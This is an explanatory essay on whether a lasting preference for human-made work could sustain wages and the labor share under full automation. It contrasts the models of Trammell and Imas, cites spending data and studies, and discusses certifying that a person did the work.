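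Imas uses the example of Starbucks, which sells a standardized product that machines can easily make. The company automated more of its coffee-making and tried to run its shops with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that better seating, ceramic cups and handwritten notes from baristas had persuaded more people to linger.

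Of these changes, only the handwritten notes resemble the handmade effect. A comfortable chair would please customers even if a machine served the coffee, and extra staff can shorten queues and keep tables clean. Starbucks also never removed its baristas altogether, so its customers compared well-staffed shops with thinly staffed ones and never had to choose between a person and a machine that did the whole job equally well.

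## Would that taste stop the labor share from shrinking, and who would earn from it?

Wages, the labor share and the number of people in human-intrinsic work can move in different directions. Suppose income in an economy is $100 per person, of which $60 is wages. Automation then raises income to $10,000 per person and wages to $600. Workers can buy ten times as much, but the labor share has dropped from 60 percent to 6 percent. That 6 percent might support millions of nurses and musicians, or most of it might go to a few hundred stars.

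Trammell, whose two-good model makes the best case for human work, still expects the labor share to approach zero in the long run. He takes no firm position on wages, though they rise in the simplest models because people keep an advantage in whatever robots are relatively worst at. He compares workers to Italians, who earn more because the rest of the world exists but receive only a small part of the world's income. He also thinks a labor share below 5 percent, or one earned mostly by a few top entertainers, would leave society about as unequal as a share of zero.

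Imas accepts that the labor share may fall but not that it will approach zero, so the two economists do disagree.

### Other things stay scarce too

Human work gains in the two-good model because it is the only thing that stays scarce. Trammell lists many other scarce things, including natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and products under patent. Any of these could absorb the money that people stop spending on cheap machine-made goods. None is close to doing so today. Mining, for example, makes up only 1.2 percent of American GDP. But human-intrinsic work also starts from a small share. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

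Other goods keep their value because buyers use them to beat rivals. If a company's sales depend on its share of all advertising, doubling everyone's advertising leaves each company's share unchanged, and one more advertisement is worth half as much as before. Total spending on advertising then stays the same, which stops the labor share from reaching 100 percent but doesn't push it to zero. Military spending could reduce the labor share more. If the larger force almost always wins, each side's reason to add weapons doesn't weaken as the forces grow, and weapons could take an ever larger share of income.

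Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may take much of the economy's income, and claims only that labor will keep a substantial part. This answer is reasonable in most cases, because several scarce things can share that income. But it fails if someone always wants more of what machines produce. Trammell imagines a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. She would save more than other people and always have a use for another machine, so in principle she alone could drive the labor share to zero.

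The two also disagree about status. Imas expects rich people to keep paying for human work because they want what others can't have. Trammell replies that they can also compete for status by owning things that produce income, such as sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies. People who compete this way keep more of their money than people who pay for an entourage, so their share of the world's wealth would grow. This would take a long time, though, and taxes or divided inheritances could interrupt it.

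### Human services take time

A concert costs an evening as well as the price of a ticket. Trammell adds this cost to his model by letting L stand for the fraction of their time that people give to a human-intrinsic good, and N for the quality of the machine-made alternatives:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

Someone who spends all their time on the human good has a well-being of 1, and someone who spends none on it has a well-being of N(1 − e^−K). When K and N are both 1, the second figure is 0.63, so people spend all their time on the human good. When N is 2, it is 1.26, and they spend no time on the human good, even if it is free and they enjoy it as much as before.

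The switch is sudden because the formula makes every hour with the human good equally valuable. If people value the first concert of the year more than the tenth, they would probably cut back gradually and still go to a few.

Trammell gives the example of passengers who prefer a Waymo to an Uber with a driver and wouldn't choose the Uber even if it were free. A reader objected that a driver is incidental to a taxi ride, whereas some services stop being the same service without a person. That is true, but those services still compete with machine-made ones for people's time. Someone might skip a concert to stay home with a machine-made experience, even one that is nothing like a concert.

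The argument is weaker where human work takes up little of the buyer's time. Trammell points out that a listener can enjoy the result of a musician's years of practice in three minutes. Childcare gives parents time back, and drinking from a handmade mug takes no longer than drinking from a factory one. Trammell extends the argument to space, since a handmade chair takes the place of a more comfortable machine-made one, but this matters only if the difference is noticeable. The time cost is therefore a bigger threat to lessons, therapy and live performance than to crafts.

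### Machines can invent new goods

In the two-good model, the well-being that people can get from machine goods has a fixed ceiling. Trammell doubts that it would stay fixed once machines can do research. He rewrites the model with a ceiling, N, that new inventions can raise:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose L is 1 and the ceiling N rises in step with machine output K, so that K/N stays at 1. One more machine good is then always worth as much as one more unit of human work, so spending on machine goods is K times spending on labor, and the labor share is 1/(1 + K). The table compares this case with one where the ceiling stays at 1.

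| Machine goods (K) | Labor share, ceiling fixed | Labor share, ceiling rises with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 9 | 99.7 percent | 10 percent |
| 99 | almost 100 percent | 1 percent |

People like human work equally well in both columns. The whole difference comes from whether machines keep finding new things for people to want.

A slowdown in invention wouldn't necessarily help workers. If new ideas became harder to find, Trammell expects spending to shift from making goods to inventing them, and machines would do the inventing too. American spending on research and development has already risen from less than 1 percent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 percent today.

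Trammell's historical evidence starts with Mongolia in the year 1000, where an economist could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their income on songs. After a thousand years of growth, the share of income that people spend on performers is still close to zero. He attributes this to inventions such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

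He also cites the soda market, where Coca-Cola Original's share of American sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though its maker could limit supply and no other company could sell the same drink. A growing range of other drinks satisfied enough of the same customers that rivals didn't need to copy Coke exactly.

The comparison with soda may not fit human work, because human work is a broad category, not a single product. People can invent new kinds of performance and care just as companies invent new drinks. According to *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), new kinds of work offset automation partly by creating new areas of human expertise that customers pay extra for, which helps explain why the labor share held up for so long.

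Under full automation, however, machines could acquire the new expertise too, so only new work that customers specifically want from a person would be safe. Trammell expects there to be less of it, because human abilities limit what people can offer, while advanced machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

### What happened as households got richer

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) combined household spending data with estimates of how much of each product's price pays for labor. Richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, so economic growth pushed the American labor share up. Cheaper equipment pushed it down by encouraging firms to replace workers. A draft of the paper (Hubmer, 2018) gives the size of each effect in percentage points.

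| Effect on the US labor share | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replacing labor in production | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer households buying more labor-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switching to goods that became cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

Rising incomes offset about two-thirds of the loss to machines over the whole period. They kept the labor share steady until the early 1980s, when equipment prices began to fall faster. Imas concludes that demand can shift toward labor-intensive work even while the overall labor share falls. Trammell concludes that new uses for machines can outweigh such a shift.

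Goos and van't Klooster (2026) are more hopeful. In *Latent changes in the labour share*, they found that large changes in consumer demand had roughly cancelled out across sectors of the American economy. They argue that AI need not keep lowering the labor share, because these changes could stop cancelling out.

None of this research measures a taste for human work. Hubmer counts all the labor behind a product, including work at its suppliers. Part of a hospital bill, for example, goes to laboratory staff and billing clerks whom the patient never meets, and few patients would object if machines replaced them. Much of the 7.7-point gain could therefore disappear under full automation, even if richer households kept buying the same services.

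### Do 50 million jobs depend on a wish for human contact?

Imas thinks performers are too narrow a measure, because the nearly 50 million jobs he classes as relational in the United States also include work in care, education and hospitality. He also notes that very rich people, who could afford almost anything, buy handmade clothes, hand-prepared food and art by particular artists.

The decline of craftwork during industrialization doesn't worry him much. A factory shirt met the basic need for clothing at a fraction of the old cost, and most households were too poor to pay more for a tailor's work. He expects demand to return to human work once basic goods are cheap and people have money to spare.

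Trammell gives a different reason why nursing and teaching still employ so many people. Human minds and hands have been far more capable than anything else available, so employers had no choice. We can't tell from these jobs alone which explanation is right, because nobody has yet offered patients a robot that does everything a good nurse does.

Customers may want a person for only some of the tasks in a job. A nurse measures doses, changes dressings, lifts patients, keeps records and sits with people who are frightened. Most patients would probably let a reliable machine do everything but the last. Suppose customers want a person for one-fifth of the hours in Imas's 50 million jobs. If they bought no more personal attention than they do now, it would fill only 10 million full-time jobs, so they would have to buy five times as much to keep all 50 million people at work. Imas expects the personal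 part of these jobs to grow as machines take over the rest, but the current number of jobs doesn't show that it will grow fivefold.

Trammell also rejects the evidence from rich households. In a comment under Imas's essay, he argues that today's billionaires can't show how ordinary people will spend once they are equally rich. The budget of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would tell us little about the budget of an American living on $40,000 in 2026, because many of the things Americans buy didn't exist then. Rich people in every period may spend a larger share of their money on human work than their poorer neighbors do, while the average share stays low because new products keep appearing.

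Imas answered that medieval buyers had no automated alternatives, whereas today's rich can choose from a huge range of mass-produced goods and still favor services with a human element. This makes modern spending the better guide, but it can't show how people would respond to products that only advanced AI could invent.

### A small premium tier

Even a lasting taste for human work might benefit few workers. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) predicts that income will be concentrated in two groups. Owners of AI systems would take a large and growing amount, and a small group of workers would earn high pay because customers want proof that a person was involved.

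Ordinary knowledge workers in the middle would lose out. Many could keep their jobs and even become more productive, but their skills would be less scarce once AI helped other people produce similar work. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that these workers get their bargaining power from scarcity.

They expect premium pay in three kinds of work. Therapists and tutors offer attention they have chosen to give. Potters and tailors sell objects that carry a trace of their effort, and the paper cites the 2015 research on handmade goods here. Doctors, lawyers and engineers accept legal responsibility for their decisions. This last group depends more on law than on taste, and could lose its protection if governments changed liability rules.

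The customers would mainly be rich people and institutions that need an accountable human. If wages shrink as a share of income, most workers can't afford a premium for one another's services, so owners of capital would fund much of the demand. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that this work may pay well but employ few people. They also suggest that demand for some human work might rise with its price, as it can for status goods, though they accept that nobody has documented this yet.

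Work for a rich minority could also be badly paid. Sarah O'Connor warns in a 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times, that many people could end up competing to please a small elite. She finds this much less appealing than a world where everyone shops at one another's craft markets.

Arithmetic supports her concern. If one person in a hundred owned almost everything, there would be 99 potential workers for each owner. Fewer than three full-time workers could give an owner one-to-one attention for all 112 waking hours of the week. The other 96 would have to make things in advance, work in groups or find other customers. With so many workers competing for so few buyers, pay could be low even if the buyers strongly preferred humans.

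### Proving that a person did the work

Workers can earn a premium for human-made goods only if buyers believe a person made them, and buyers often can't tell human work from AI work. Suppose people would pay $10 for an AI-generated print and $14 for a human-made one. If they know that half of the prints labeled "human-made" are fakes, they might offer about $12 for any print with that label. Honest artists would then lose $2 per print, half their premium, while sellers of fakes would get $2 more than an AI-generated print is worth to buyers.

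McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat proof of human work as part of the labor market's basic infrastructure, and not as a luxury label for shoppers. They propose five rules:

- Certificates should describe how people did the work, and not just the finished file.
- For work that combines people and AI, they should state who wrote it, who reviewed it and who is responsible for it.
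- Workers should be able to prove their role without constant monitoring.
- They should be able to take their certificates from one platform to another.
- Outside auditors should check any system that scores how "authentic" a worker is.

Existing technology does only part of this. C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's history, can show which device or program produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) explains that it doesn't prove a person made the content without AI. Automatic detection can harm the people it should protect. *Dream machine* (2026) describes how YouTube's system labeled a stop-motion animator's film as AI-generated, although she had made it by hand, frame by frame.

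Publishing already has several certificates. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets writers certify that a human wrote the text of their book. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) reports that the Writers' Union of Canada launched its own program in late November 2026, and that one of the first questions it faced was how it would check that authors were honest. In music, the Hypebot guest column *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) calls for independent certification because a seller's word isn't enough.

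The British organization Books by People interviews publishers, then examines each book's manuscript history and copyright agreements and analyzes the text, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*. These checks make cheating harder than a signed promise does, but they take more work.

In response to the objection that machines will learn to fake authenticity, McGurk and Khachaturov predict that rich buyers will at first rely on makers they know personally, and that formal certificates will follow as fakes spread. O'Connor has already met illustrators who film themselves working to reassure customers. But AI can also imitate such videos, and the prediction assumes that certifiers can keep up with the fakers.

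Certification could also turn into surveillance, or give platforms a new way to take the premium. McGurk and Khachaturov respond that certifiers should collect as little information as possible and never monitor workers' emotions, and that workers should help run the system. A fixed fee is a harder problem because it favors people who sell more. If a certificate costs $200 a year and adds $4 to the price of each print, an artist who sells 50 prints gains nothing, while one who sells 1,000 keeps 95 percent of the premium. Care workers, many of them women and migrants on low pay, may be among the least able to afford the fee, even though their work depends heavily on human contact.
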